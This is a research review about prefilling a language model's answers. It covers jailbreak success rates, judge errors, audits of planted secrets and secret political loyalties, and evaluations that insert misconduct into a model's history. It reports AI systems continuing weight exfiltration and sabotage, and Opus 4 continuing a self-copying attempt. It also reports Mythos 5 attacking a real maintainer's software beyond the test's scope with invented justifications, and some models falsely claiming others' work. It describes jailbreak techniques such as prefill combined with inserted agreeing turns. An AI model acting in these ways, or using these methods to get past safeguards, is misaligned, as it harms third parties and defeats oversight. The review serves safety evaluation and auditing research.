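The nonzero rates are also hard to interpret. Do's article gives no rate without the attack and does not explain how the company decided whether an attempt had succeeded. One of its examples of malicious code is a one-line script that only displays a message, like those used for demonstrations in web-security courses. In another example, the model revealed its real system prompt but surrounded it with settings that did not exist. The most effective attacks combined a prefill with past-turn insertion, adding an earlier assistant message that agreed to unrestricted behavior. The test shows that several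 commercial models were still not fully resistant, but it does not show how much of the effect came from the prefill.

### One attempt or many

Qwen3-32B appears in two of these tests with very different results. In Trend Micro's test, 3.3% of individual attempts succeeded. Struppek and colleagues reported an any-strategy rate of 97.8%, which counts a request as answered if any of 115 attempts worked. The tests also used different requests, openings and judges.

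Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 3.3% and *n* at 115, this comes to 98%, so the counting method alone can turn a rate of a few percent into one near 100%. The close match with the measured 97.8% is a coincidence, given how much else differed.

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are harder than others and similar openings tend to fail on the same requests. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) show how much this can vary. They tested three open-weight models of similar size on 100 AdvBench requests, using three simple openings that differed mainly in formatting. Without an attack, each model refused more than 93% of the requests.

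Gemma-7B complied with about 21% of the requests after its best single opening and 22% after at least one of the three, so the extra attempts added almost nothing. Two independent openings that each worked on a fifth of the requests would together have reached 36%. Llama-3.1-8B complied with roughly 75% after the best opening and 90% after at least one of the three. For Qwen3-8B, the standard opening worked on 61% of the requests and a slightly reformatted one on 98%, which left little for further attempts to add. An attacker who tries a few openings may therefore gain mostly by finding the one that works best on the model.

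Models' refusal rates on plain requests didn't predict how they responded to the attack. Qwen3-8B complied least often without an attack and most often with one. Gemma-7B frequently started to comply, then broke off and refused, sometimes in the middle of an incoherent reply. A test of plain requests can't measure this ability to stop and refuse, which the invented example put at 70%.

The right way to count depends on the attacker. The any-strategy rate fits someone who runs a model at home and can recognize a good answer, because they can repeat a request as often as they like and keep the best reply. The same person would get far fewer attempts on a service that suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests.

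### How far to trust the judges

Automatic judges sometimes miss harmful replies and sometimes flag harmless ones. Vega and colleagues used a model called Llama Guard as the judge and compared its labels with one researcher's reading of the Llama 2 replies. The longer opening's success rate was 66.2% by Llama Guard's labels and 90.9% by the researcher's. They concluded that Llama Guard labeled too few replies harmful, probably because it relied on apologetic phrases and gave too little weight to the text that followed them.

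Llama Guard flagged 66% of the replies that the researcher considered harmful and 68% of those the researcher considered safe. Its verdicts on these replies were therefore almost no help in telling which were harmful, even though its overall rate looked plausible. This suggests a worse problem than a rate that is too low, because correcting the total would not make the individual verdicts more accurate. The 68% figure is uncertain because only about one reply in eleven was safe, and the comparison relies on a single reader.

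Dotsinski and Eustratiadis found the same problem with their first judge, Llama-3.1-8B. They read its verdicts and saw that it tended to record a refusal when a reply warned about the dangers but still gave the information. They switched to a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, and told it to count useful help as compliance even if the reply had begun with a refusal.

A simpler kind of judge looks for set phrases in the reply. Li and colleagues used one alongside their language-model judge, and for the fixed opening on Gemini 2.0 Flash, phrase matching gave a success rate of 66.4%, compared with 48.7% from the language model. They suggest that a reply can contain a listed phrase even when the model is trying to refuse. But on Gemini 2.0 Pro, phrase matching gave the lower rate, so the error isn't always in the same direction.

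The two judges in the study of 50 models also often disagreed. For GPT-OSS-120B with openings in its reasoning, the any-strategy rate was 40.2% according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 84.4% according to Qwen3Guard, but only 25.1% when both had to pass the same reply. For the best strategy on Qwen3-Next Thinking, the joint rate was even further below the separate rates, at 32.4% compared with 87.7% and 97.2%. One reason may be that some replies contain harmful reasoning followed by a refusal, which makes them hard to put in one category.

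Struppek and colleagues call the joint rate a conservative lower bound. It guards against one judge's mistakes, but not against mistakes that both make. They also read some replies themselves and found a few errors in each direction, which they did not think affected the overall trends. That conclusion is easy to accept for models such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, where both judges and the joint rate show a large increase. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the exact rate depends so much on the judge that only the direction of the change is reliable.

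### Whether the answer is any use

A compliant reply may still be useless to the attacker. Vega and colleagues found it easy to get a harmful reply but much harder to get a high-quality one. Some of the replies they counted as successes contained only very general information, and others may have been wrong.

The study of 50 models used a stricter standard, requiring a reply to score at least 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. The researchers also tested whether prefills make a model less capable by applying them to harmless mathematics problems. When its reasoning was left empty, GPT-OSS-120B's score usually fell from 96.2% by between 10 and 54 percentage points, depending on the strategy. The tailored opening, which kept the reasoning, lowered the score by only 4.8 points. Qwen3-Next lost little or nothing with most strategies. An attacker who gets past refusals by removing a model's reasoning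 can thus end up with a much weaker model, but prefilling does not always have this effect.

The study also compared the prefilled replies with those of uncensored versions of the same models, whose weights other people had edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of replies for clarity, completeness and depth. For GPT-OSS-120B, it preferred the prefilled reply in 86.9% of cases. For Qwen3-Next, it preferred the uncensored model's reply in 85.8% of cases for the Instruct version and 92.2% for the Thinking version. How well a prefill substitutes for an uncensored model therefore varies by model, although a clear and detailed reply can still be wrong.

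Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required sensitive expertise. They expect that most were, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. This is less convincing for GPT-OSS-120B without its reasoning, since its score on a set of difficult science questions fell by an average of 14.8 points, though they argue that harmful requests often need only factual knowledge. Most of the harmful requests were general questions that called for little reasoning, so even a success rate near 100% doesn't show whether a prefilled model could guide someone through technically difficult work.

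## Can a supplied opening make a model reveal what it hides?

A model that has learned to keep a secret usually deflects questions about it, but a supplied opening may get past that deflection as it gets past other refusals. Auditors, who examine models for hidden knowledge or aims, therefore use prefills for elicitation, which means getting a model to reveal what ordinary questions don't. Their results are harder to check than an attacker's. An attacker can see whether a reply contains the instructions they asked for, but if a model completes the sentence "My secret is", the auditor can't tell from the reply alone whether the secret is real.

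Researchers get around this by planting the secret themselves. They train a model to know a fact or behave in a certain way without admitting it. An auditor who does not know the answer then tries several methods, and the researchers count how often each one leads to the right guess.

### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

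- **A secret word.** A version of Gemma 2 9B played a guessing game in which it gave hints about one word, such as "gold", but never said it. The word did not appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from the hints.
- **The user's gender.** Another version answered questions such as how much iron the user needed each day as if every user were a woman, or in a second variant a man. It denied knowing the user's gender when asked.
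- **A side constraint.** Llama 3.3 70B received an extra instruction with each question, for example to answer in the style of a telegram. The instruction was in Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The model learned to follow it without revealing what it said.

The auditor was a smaller language model that was given the kind of secret to look for. It read a direct question, such as "What gender do you have on file for me?", the audited model's reply, and any extra information the method under test produced. It then made one guess, except for the side constraint, where it made five and another model scored the best one for similarity to the real instruction.

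The prefill method gave the model an opening that announced the secret and stopped just before stating it, and the auditor received the model's continuation. A related method had the model complete the start of a user's message instead, on the theory that the model keeps secrets mainly when it writes as the assistant. Many-shot prompting filled the input with invented conversations in which an assistant revealed secrets. Another method added random noise to the model's hidden states.

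The remaining methods read the hidden states directly. The logit lens converts a state from a middle layer into a list of likely next tokens. Token similarity lists the tokens whose representations are closest to the state. A sparse autoencoder breaks the state into features with short descriptions. The table gives the auditor's success rate in percent, or the similarity score for the side constraint.

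| Extra information for the auditor | Secret word | Side constraint | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Many-shot prompting | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Noise in the hidden states | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Token similarity | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Prefill | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Start of a user's message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

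The gender result is the more impressive of the two successes. No prompt mentioned the gender, so the model could only have learned it in training. The rate is also an average over models trained on each gender, so an opening that made every model say "female" would have scored 50%.

For the side constraint, the prompt already contained the answer in encoded form, and Llama 3.3 70B could decode some Base64 before the researchers trained it. The opening mainly got past the model's refusal to decode that text, which is closer to an ordinary prefill attack than to the discovery of hidden knowledge.

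Prefills almost always failed to reveal the secret word. The model seldom refused to complete the sentence, but it usually gave a wrong word, often the word "secret" itself. When Cywiński and colleagues asked for the word in another language and used the same opening, the model revealed it far more often. Asking in another language without the opening did little. The researchers suspect that training had suppressed the English token for the word but left its translations alone. The auditor could also guess the word from the model's ordinary hints, succeeding 42.1% of the time from the hint alone and 84.0% with the logit lens.

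### The choice of opening

Before the main test, Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings for each kind of secret on a separate set of questions. All ten openings about the secret word scored 0%. The ten about the side constraint scored between 98% and 100% for similarity. The ten about gender meant nearly the same thing, but their success rates ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%. The best one referred to the gender the model had "concluded", and the worst one referred to what its "analysis shows".

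The main test used the opening that worked best for gender. The researchers tuned the other methods too, so the comparison between methods is reasonable. But they could pick the best opening only because they knew the answers, and an auditor examining a real model wouldn't know them. The ten gender openings averaged 58.9%, so an auditor who picked one at random would, on average, have done only a little better than a coin toss.

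Trying many openings also helps an auditor less than an attacker. An attacker can keep the one reply that worked, but an auditor who tries ten openings may get six replies that name one gender and four that name the other, and have no way to tell which openings to trust.

### An auditing agent with a prefill tool

In these tests, the researchers wrote the openings. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an automated auditor write them and gave it a much wider range of hidden behaviors to find. They trained 14 behaviors into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behavior in four ways, producing 56 models.

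The four ways combined two methods of planting the behavior with two methods of training the model not to confess. Some models learned the behavior from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 documents that described it. To prevent confessions, one method used only examples of replies that gave nothing away, and a stricter one also penalized confessions. Both methods of preventing confessions drew on earlier attempts to extract them, some of which used prefills, so these models had already been trained to resist the technique.

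The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, and in most configurations it had one more tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool configurations.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Adding a simple prefill tool made no real difference. The agent's success rate was between 34.5% and 35.0% with each of the simple tools for prefilling, writing the user's turn and continuing plain text without a chat template.

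This is partly because the agent often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway, and such an opening changes very little.

In a second version of the tool, another model instead of the agent wrote 20 or 100 varied combinations of system prompt, question and opening, and the tool returned all the completions at once. With this version, the agent succeeded in 51.6% of runs. Only the equivalent tools for plain text (58.0%) and the user's turn (53.2%) did better, and all three outperformed every tool that worked on hidden states. In one case, the model being tested had learned from documents to be skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the improved prefill tool.

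Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it in a fixed way and had a classifier look for evidence of the hidden behavior in the output. Good results in these tests often did not carry over to the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. Besides using tools badly, the agent sometimes abandoned a promising line of questions to follow up on noise, or had the relevant evidence but did not think of the right explanation. The results with the simple prefill tool may therefore reflect the agent's weaknesses more than the limits of what prefills can reveal.

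The gains also came mostly from models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations with the stricter method against confessions, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. This may be because a model trained on documents has learned sentences about its own behavior, so a suitable opening can lead into one of them. Training on conversations doesn't necessarily teach a model to describe the behavior it learns.

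### A loyalty that prefills did not find

The clearest failure comes from Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users who expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. Otherwise, they acted as normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme intent, and at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

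Lamerton and Roger then compared audits at five levels of auditor knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor knew that the model might be secretly loyal to someone. The third level added the condition that set off the loyalty, the fourth gave the politician's name instead, and the fifth gave both. One kind of prefill began the visible answer, and another opened a block labelled as a hidden scratchpad to imitate private reasoning.

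The table shows how often, in percent, these prefills and plain questions revealed the loyalty. The ranges cover seven trained models, including one trained only on examples of the loyal behavior and three whose training data contained a much larger amount of ordinary conversation.

| What the auditor knew | Answer prefill | Scratchpad prefill | Plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3: not the politician | 0 | 0 | 0 |
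| Level 4: the politician | 0–3.3 | 0 | 0–16.7 |
| Level 5: the politician and the condition | 0–16.7 | 0–16.7 | 0–33.3 |

Each rate comes from 30 replies, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. But prefills scored zero on all seven models at each of the first three levels, which makes a rate that high unlikely overall. The other static methods also failed at those levels, so the problem is not specific to prefills. The 3.3% at level 4 represents a single reply. At level 5, the auditor already knew almost everything, so the test was closer to confirming a suspicion than to finding a secret.

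The failure is more surprising because none of the training conversations taught the models to deny the loyalty, so the openings had no trained denial to overcome. The models may have learned what to do when a certain kind of user appeared without being able to describe it. That would fit the weak results in *AuditBench* for models trained on conversations, though Lamerton and Roger did not test this explanation.

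### Does a completed sentence show what the model believes?

In the loyalty audits, some openings were statements that the model was loyal to someone, cut off just before the name. Any fluent model is likely to write a name next, whether or not it is loyal to anyone. A hidden fact can influence the completion, but so can the opening and the ordinary associations of its words.

Bayes' rule shows how much a completion should count. Let *H* mean that the model has the secret and *C* that it produces a certain completion. Then

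$$\frac{P(H\mid C)}{P(\neg H\mid C)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(C\mid H)}{P(C\mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction compares how often models with and without the secret produce the completion. If the opening suggests its own completion, both probabilities are high and the fraction is close to 1, so the auditor learns almost nothing.

Suppose errors in the gender experiment were equally common for both genders. A success rate of 95.5% then gives a fraction of 95.5 / 4.5, or about 21, which is strong evidence. For the worst of the ten openings, the fraction is 44.6 / 55.4, or about 0.8, so its completions provided almost no evidence.

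The most direct control is to run the same opening on a model without the secret, which estimates the bottom of the fraction. Lamerton and Roger did this with the three original Qwen models, and none appeared to reveal the loyalty at any level. Cywiński and colleagues report such a control only for the tools that read hidden states. For gender, comparing the two variants serves the same purpose. A control would have been most useful for the side constraint, because an untrained Llama might have decoded much of it after the same opening.

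Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a model. At the fifth level, Petri played users with extreme views. The smallest trained model gave loyal-looking replies in 40% of 20 conversations, but the same model without the training did so in 70%. The 40% rate therefore doesn't show that Petri detected the trained loyalty.

If no clean version of a model exists, an auditor can change the name in the question instead. Lamerton and Roger tried this at the fifth level on the 7-billion-parameter model, using all five of their static methods. They found apparent loyalty in 18% of replies about the politician the model was loyal to, and in 4% to 8% of replies about four others. If the rates for the others stand in for a model without the loyalty, an apparent admission is about 2 to 4.5 times as likely from a model that has it. Such an admission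 should raise the auditor's suspicion, but it is far from proof. The figures are also rough, because there were only 50 replies about each politician.

The judge needs similar care, since an opening that names the politician makes a reply look like a confession before the model has written anything. Lamerton and Roger told their judge to ignore the supplied text and warned it that models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden objectives. A reply counted only if it correctly named the politician, the condition and the behavior. Even so, they read the 106 replies the judge had flagged across all their methods and found that only 71 were real confessions.

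False confessions also misled the agent in *AuditBench*. One of the agent's tools altered models' hidden states to make their answers more honest, but the answers often described faults the models did not have. The agent succeeded 22.3% of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5% with chat alone.

The *AuditBench* scores do not measure how often the agent would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none. All 56 models had a hidden behavior, and the nine wrong guesses in a successful run did not lower its score. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in its audit. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

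An auditor can also treat a completion as a lead and test it without the opening. In one *AuditBench* case, the hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model wrote the user's turn, it kept inventing users who said they worked there. This wasn't proof, but the agent then asked ordinary questions as users from different AI companies and found the favoritism directly. Such a test avoids the problem of leading openings, and it works even if the model can recognize inserted text or is a closed model that no longer accepts prefills. However, the secret must affect how the model behaves, and the auditor has to find the circumstances in which it does. For the loyalty models, the auditor did not know those circumstances at the first two levels.

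## What is learned when a model continues words it did not write?

An auditor who prefills the start of a confession hopes the model will supply a missing fact. In other experiments, researchers already know everything in the supplied text and study how the model reacts to it. They add misconduct to a model's history and see whether it continues, alter its written reasoning and see whether its behavior changes, or prefill a random word as its answer and ask whether it meant to say it. Such experiments are informative only if the model responds to the supplied text as it would to its own, but some models can tell the two apart at least some of the time.

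### Carrying on with misconduct

Serious misconduct is hard to observe in a test that starts with no misconduct in the conversation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs, but people read a subset of those and judged every one a false alarm. Because none of the models clearly began to misbehave, the test provides little evidence about what they would do once they had.

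A misalignment-continuation evaluation starts at that later point. The tester writes misconduct into the model's earlier turns and lets the model write the next one. Wang and colleagues built such a test from 500 synthetic transcripts in which AI agents copy a model's weights out of a company, sabotage research or access data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, which were revised until Claude Sonnet 4 judged them realistic.

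For each transcript, the researchers picked a random message from the last quarter of those that showed misconduct and cut the transcript just before it. The tested model received everything up to the cut, along with the agent's tools, and wrote one response. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged only whether this new response continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

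GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. A model's release date predicted its result better than its size did. Haiku 4.5, for example, did better than Sonnet 4.5, which is larger but older.

Far fewer models admitted what had happened. Claude Opus 4.5 acknowledged the earlier misconduct most often, in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in less than 10%. The grader counted a response as aligned if the model returned to the user's legitimate task, so an agent that copied confidential files and then went back to work without telling its operator would pass. The rates also cover only one response, so they don't show whether a model that stopped would start again later.

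An earlier test gave a less reassuring result. Wang and colleagues recount that, according to Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (the report published with the models), Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself to an outside server once it believed it had begun one. Anthropic described this as too much deference to the user, in this case an earlier instance of the model. Kirk and colleagues have since developed a similar test in *Evaluating Whether AI Models Would Sabotage AI Safety Research* (2026).

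A misaligned model would find it hard to pass such a test every time. It would have to recognize that it did not write each supplied history and object to it, yet never object to misconduct it had really begun. But a model can score well without being perfect, and Wang and colleagues list several reasons why newer models might score well. They may be more inclined to return to good behavior, which is what the test is meant to measure. They may also be better at seeing that the earlier actions were wrong, at recognizing text they did not write, or at recognizing a test. Small new models also do well, which suggests that a better understanding of the misconduct is not the whole explanation. It is harder to rule out that newer models are better at recognizing text they did not write or at recognizing a test.

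### Editing the record

The same method can show what a model's behavior depends on. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer need not rest on what they wrote. To find out, a researcher changes the reasoning and keeps everything else the same. If *x* is the request, *r* the original reasoning, *r′* the edited version and *a* the original answer, the effect of the edit is

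$$\Delta = P_M(a\mid x,r)-P_M(a\mid x,r')$$

A large difference means the answer depended on the part of the reasoning that changed. A difference near zero is harder to interpret, because the answer may not have depended on that part, or the model may have corrected for the change before it answered.

Lanham and colleagues set the pattern for these studies with *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The effect of these changes on the answer varied widely between tasks. Yamaguchi and colleagues' 2025 experiments on refusal are part of the same line of research.

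By 2026, researchers were applying the method to agents that work for hours. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) studied a real incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected to the test. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggested the innocent explanation that it attacked them because it took them for simulated characters.

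The researchers tested this explanation by editing a summary of the model's work. During a long task, the software periodically replaces the record of that work with a summary, and the model continues from it. The researchers created a summary at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

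If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, enough evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. After an average of about four additions of such evidence, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs. The explicit instruction changed its behavior far more than the facts about the maintainer did.

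One possible objection is that the edits didn't fit the rest of the summary. In at least one run, Mythos 5 reasoned about contradictory statements in the summary, and a model that detects a contradiction may rely on the older material. However, the same edits changed its answers to direct questions, so it had not simply ignored them.

Mythos 5's text also looked more like justification than inference. When it found a settings file for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI, even though people who use such assistants have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument for the maintainer being simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested.

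Six of the seven models in this part of the study, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The incident also came from Mythos 5, so the other models were continuing work they had not done.

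Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which may explain part of its good result. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. As with the synthetic transcripts, good behavior could reflect either the model's aims or its awareness of the test.

### A word the model did not choose

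In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models recognize words they did not write, to learn whether they can introspect, meaning report accurately on their own internal states. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, then prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

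The models could have worked out from the conversation alone that the prefilled word was unintended, since "bread" is a strange response to an unrelated sentence. To test whether they also used their earlier internal states, Lindsey changed those states without changing the visible conversation. He added a pattern of hidden-state activity that represents bread while the model processed the original sentence, before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for saying it.

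Lindsey repeated the procedure with 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and ran two controls. One added the pattern for a different random word, to test whether any disturbance would have the same effect. The other added the right pattern only after the prefilled word, while the model read the follow-up question, to test whether the timing mattered. Neither had a similar effect, so the model's judgment about whether it had meant the word depended on its internal state before the word appeared. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and weaker in most other Claude models.

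This does not prove that the model remembers an intention, because the added pattern could instead make the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" looks like a sensible answer to it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, which rules out the pattern having overwritten the text, but not a subtler change in how the model interpreted it. He describes possible mechanisms ranging from working the answer out again from the text to reading a stored plan. He also stresses that the introspective abilities in his experiments are highly unreliable.

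The result complicates other experiments with prefills, because a model that can compare a word with its own earlier state might detect an inserted passage even when the passage perfectly imitates the model's style.

### Detecting a prefill and resisting it

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* turns this possibility into a general objection. If a model recognizes supplied text as foreign, it may be reacting to the insertion rather than to the content. Wang and colleagues define prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish its own text from text that someone inserted or edited on the assistant's side.

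Harmful text is a poor way to measure this, because a model that rejects a description of its own crimes may have noticed that it didn't write the description, or it may just object to crime. Wang and colleagues therefore asked about harmless preferences. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept it for a given model only if that model chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 such stable preferences. Eight models both accepted prefills and had enough stable preferences to test.

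The researchers then supplied text for or against the model's usual choice at the start of the answer, at the start of the reasoning, or as an earlier turn. For the main results, the tested model had written this text in a separate conversation when told to argue for a given option. The style was therefore close to the model's own, which probably made the text harder to detect than the text in most evaluations.

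The study measured two outcomes. *Detection* means the model answered "not me" instead of "me" when asked afterwards whether anyone had tampered with its earlier text. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning. *Resistance* means its final choice went against the supplied text, whether or not it remarked on that text. GPT-5 judged whether the model had resisted, and a second judge model closely agreed.

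A model could detect every insertion by always answering "not me", so the researchers used balanced accuracy, which also counts mistakes about the model's own text:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{not me}\mid\text{inserted}]+\Pr[\text{me}\mid\text{own}]\big)$$

With opposing text in its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%, where chance is 50%. It never disowned its own text, so the second term is 100% and the first, the share of insertions it detected, must be about 35%. When the opposing text was in an earlier turn, it detected only 9%.

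When opposing text was inserted into its reasoning, Opus 4.5 kept its original choice in 48.6% of cases. The inserted text changed the model's choice about half the time, even on questions where it had given the same answer seven times out of seven.

Detection often occurred without resistance, or resistance without detection. The table shows the percentage of cases in which Opus 4.5 did only one of the two when the text opposed its preference.

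| Position of the supplied text | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 11 | 25 |
| Start of the answer | 28 | 12 |
| Earlier turn | 4 | 28 |

Prefilled answers and inserted turns differ in their effects roughly as the mechanism would suggest, because a prefilled answer commits the model within the sentence it has to finish and an inserted turn does not. When Opus 4.5 resisted an inserted turn, it most often did so without commenting on what it had supposedly said before.

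### What makes a model turn back

The important question for the other experiments is whether models resist supplied text because they recognize it as foreign. Wang and colleagues examined this by varying style and content separately. Having other models rephrase the text while keeping its arguments multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it by about 4.7, but had no clear effect on resistance in their preferred statistical model. Using text that argued against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32, and the odds of detection by only 1.7.

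In the preference tests, a foreign style made detection much more likely but left behavior nearly unchanged. The model seems to have returned to its usual choice mainly because the supplied text conflicted with that choice. These results weaken the objection for studies of edited reasoning. If a researcher replaces part of a model's reasoning with another model's text and the answer doesn't change, the model is less likely to have discounted the text because of its foreign style.

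A test with 331 more serious questions, on subjects such as seeking power, deceiving people and everyday morality, supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.5 now resisted opposing text in its reasoning in 86.8% of cases, but its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7%, barely above chance. It almost never denied writing the text. Instead, it criticized the question as leading or treated the supplied position as its own mistake, in one case saying that it had been overthinking. A model can therefore reject objectionable text without recognizing that someone else wrote it.

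However, recognition does affect behavior once something alerts the model to possible insertions. When a system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that its earlier text might be an insertion, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the text appeared. The main results also understate the model's ability to detect insertions. When questioned with the most effective method, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

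Models seldom mention an insertion unless they are warned or asked about it. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations with text from other sources and gave the conversations to 14 models. When the models were asked how likely it was that a given turn was foreign, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a randomly chosen replaced turn as more suspicious than a randomly chosen original turn about 80% of the time. But when the models only had to continue the conversation, each mentioned tampering in less than 1% of cases. They may have noticed insertions without saying so, but nothing in these continuations suggests that this was common.

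### The misconduct transcripts again

After the models had responded to the 500 misconduct transcripts, Wang and colleagues asked them whether they had written the earlier messages or the messages had been inserted. Another model had written them, and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified them as not its own in 88% of cases. This rate is much higher than the detection rates for harmless preferences.

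If the model had already recognized these transcripts when it responded, its good behavior would say much less about its aims. Let *A* be the share of transcripts in which a model stops the misconduct and *q* the share that it recognizes as foreign. In the worst case, it stops whenever it recognizes the transcript. Among the transcripts that it takes for its own, it then stops in a share of only

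$$\frac{A-q}{1-q}$$

For a hypothetical model with GPT-5.2's 94% and Opus 4.5's 88%, the result would be 0.06 / 0.12, or 50%. Such a model could look almost perfectly aligned and still continue half of the misconduct it believed it had started. If recognition made no difference to its behavior, the result would be 94% instead of 50%. The test alone can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

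The 88% may overstate how often the model recognizes text it did not write, because there was no control. For the harmless preferences, the researchers could check how often a model disowned its own text. The same check for misconduct would require transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had itself committed egregious misconduct, and these are hard to obtain. Without them, the model might be denying any transcript that shows misconduct, including one it did write. The question also mentioned prefill attacks and came after the model had responded, so a denial does not show that the model already thought the text was not its own when it responded.

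The results on serious questions make the worst case less likely, since Opus 4.5 rejected most of the objectionable text without recognizing that it hadn't written it. But those questions were short, and each included only one supplied passage. A long transcript by another model contains many more clues to its origin, so the two results may not conflict.

### Clues that have nothing to do with authorship

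As a control, Wang and colleagues used harmless transcripts, which models can produce themselves. They had six models write software fixes, carry out office-type tasks as agents and hold everyday chats, then asked models whether the work was their own. The results varied so much that they are hard to describe as a single ability. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on the software transcripts and 52.3% on the chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41.0% on the software and 74.0% on the chats. When the question included an invitation to reason first, Opus 4.5's score on the software transcripts fell to 52.2%.

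Some models appeared to judge authorship by whether the work had succeeded. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a software fix if it had worked and to disown it if it had failed. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote that it remembered the whole thinking process. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. When a model does this, a high rate of "not me" answers is not evidence that it can tell its own work from others' work.

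A fault in the test software supplied another clue. Inspect, the program the researchers used to run their evaluations, stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2. When it reloaded those messages and sent them to another model, it could append the identifier to the text in a hidden tag. The tag didn't appear in Inspect's viewer, but it was in the text the model received. Opus 4.5 cited the tag as a reason for disowning one message, saying it would not put hidden tracking data in a reply. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's results by 24 percentage points on the chats, and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on the software transcripts.

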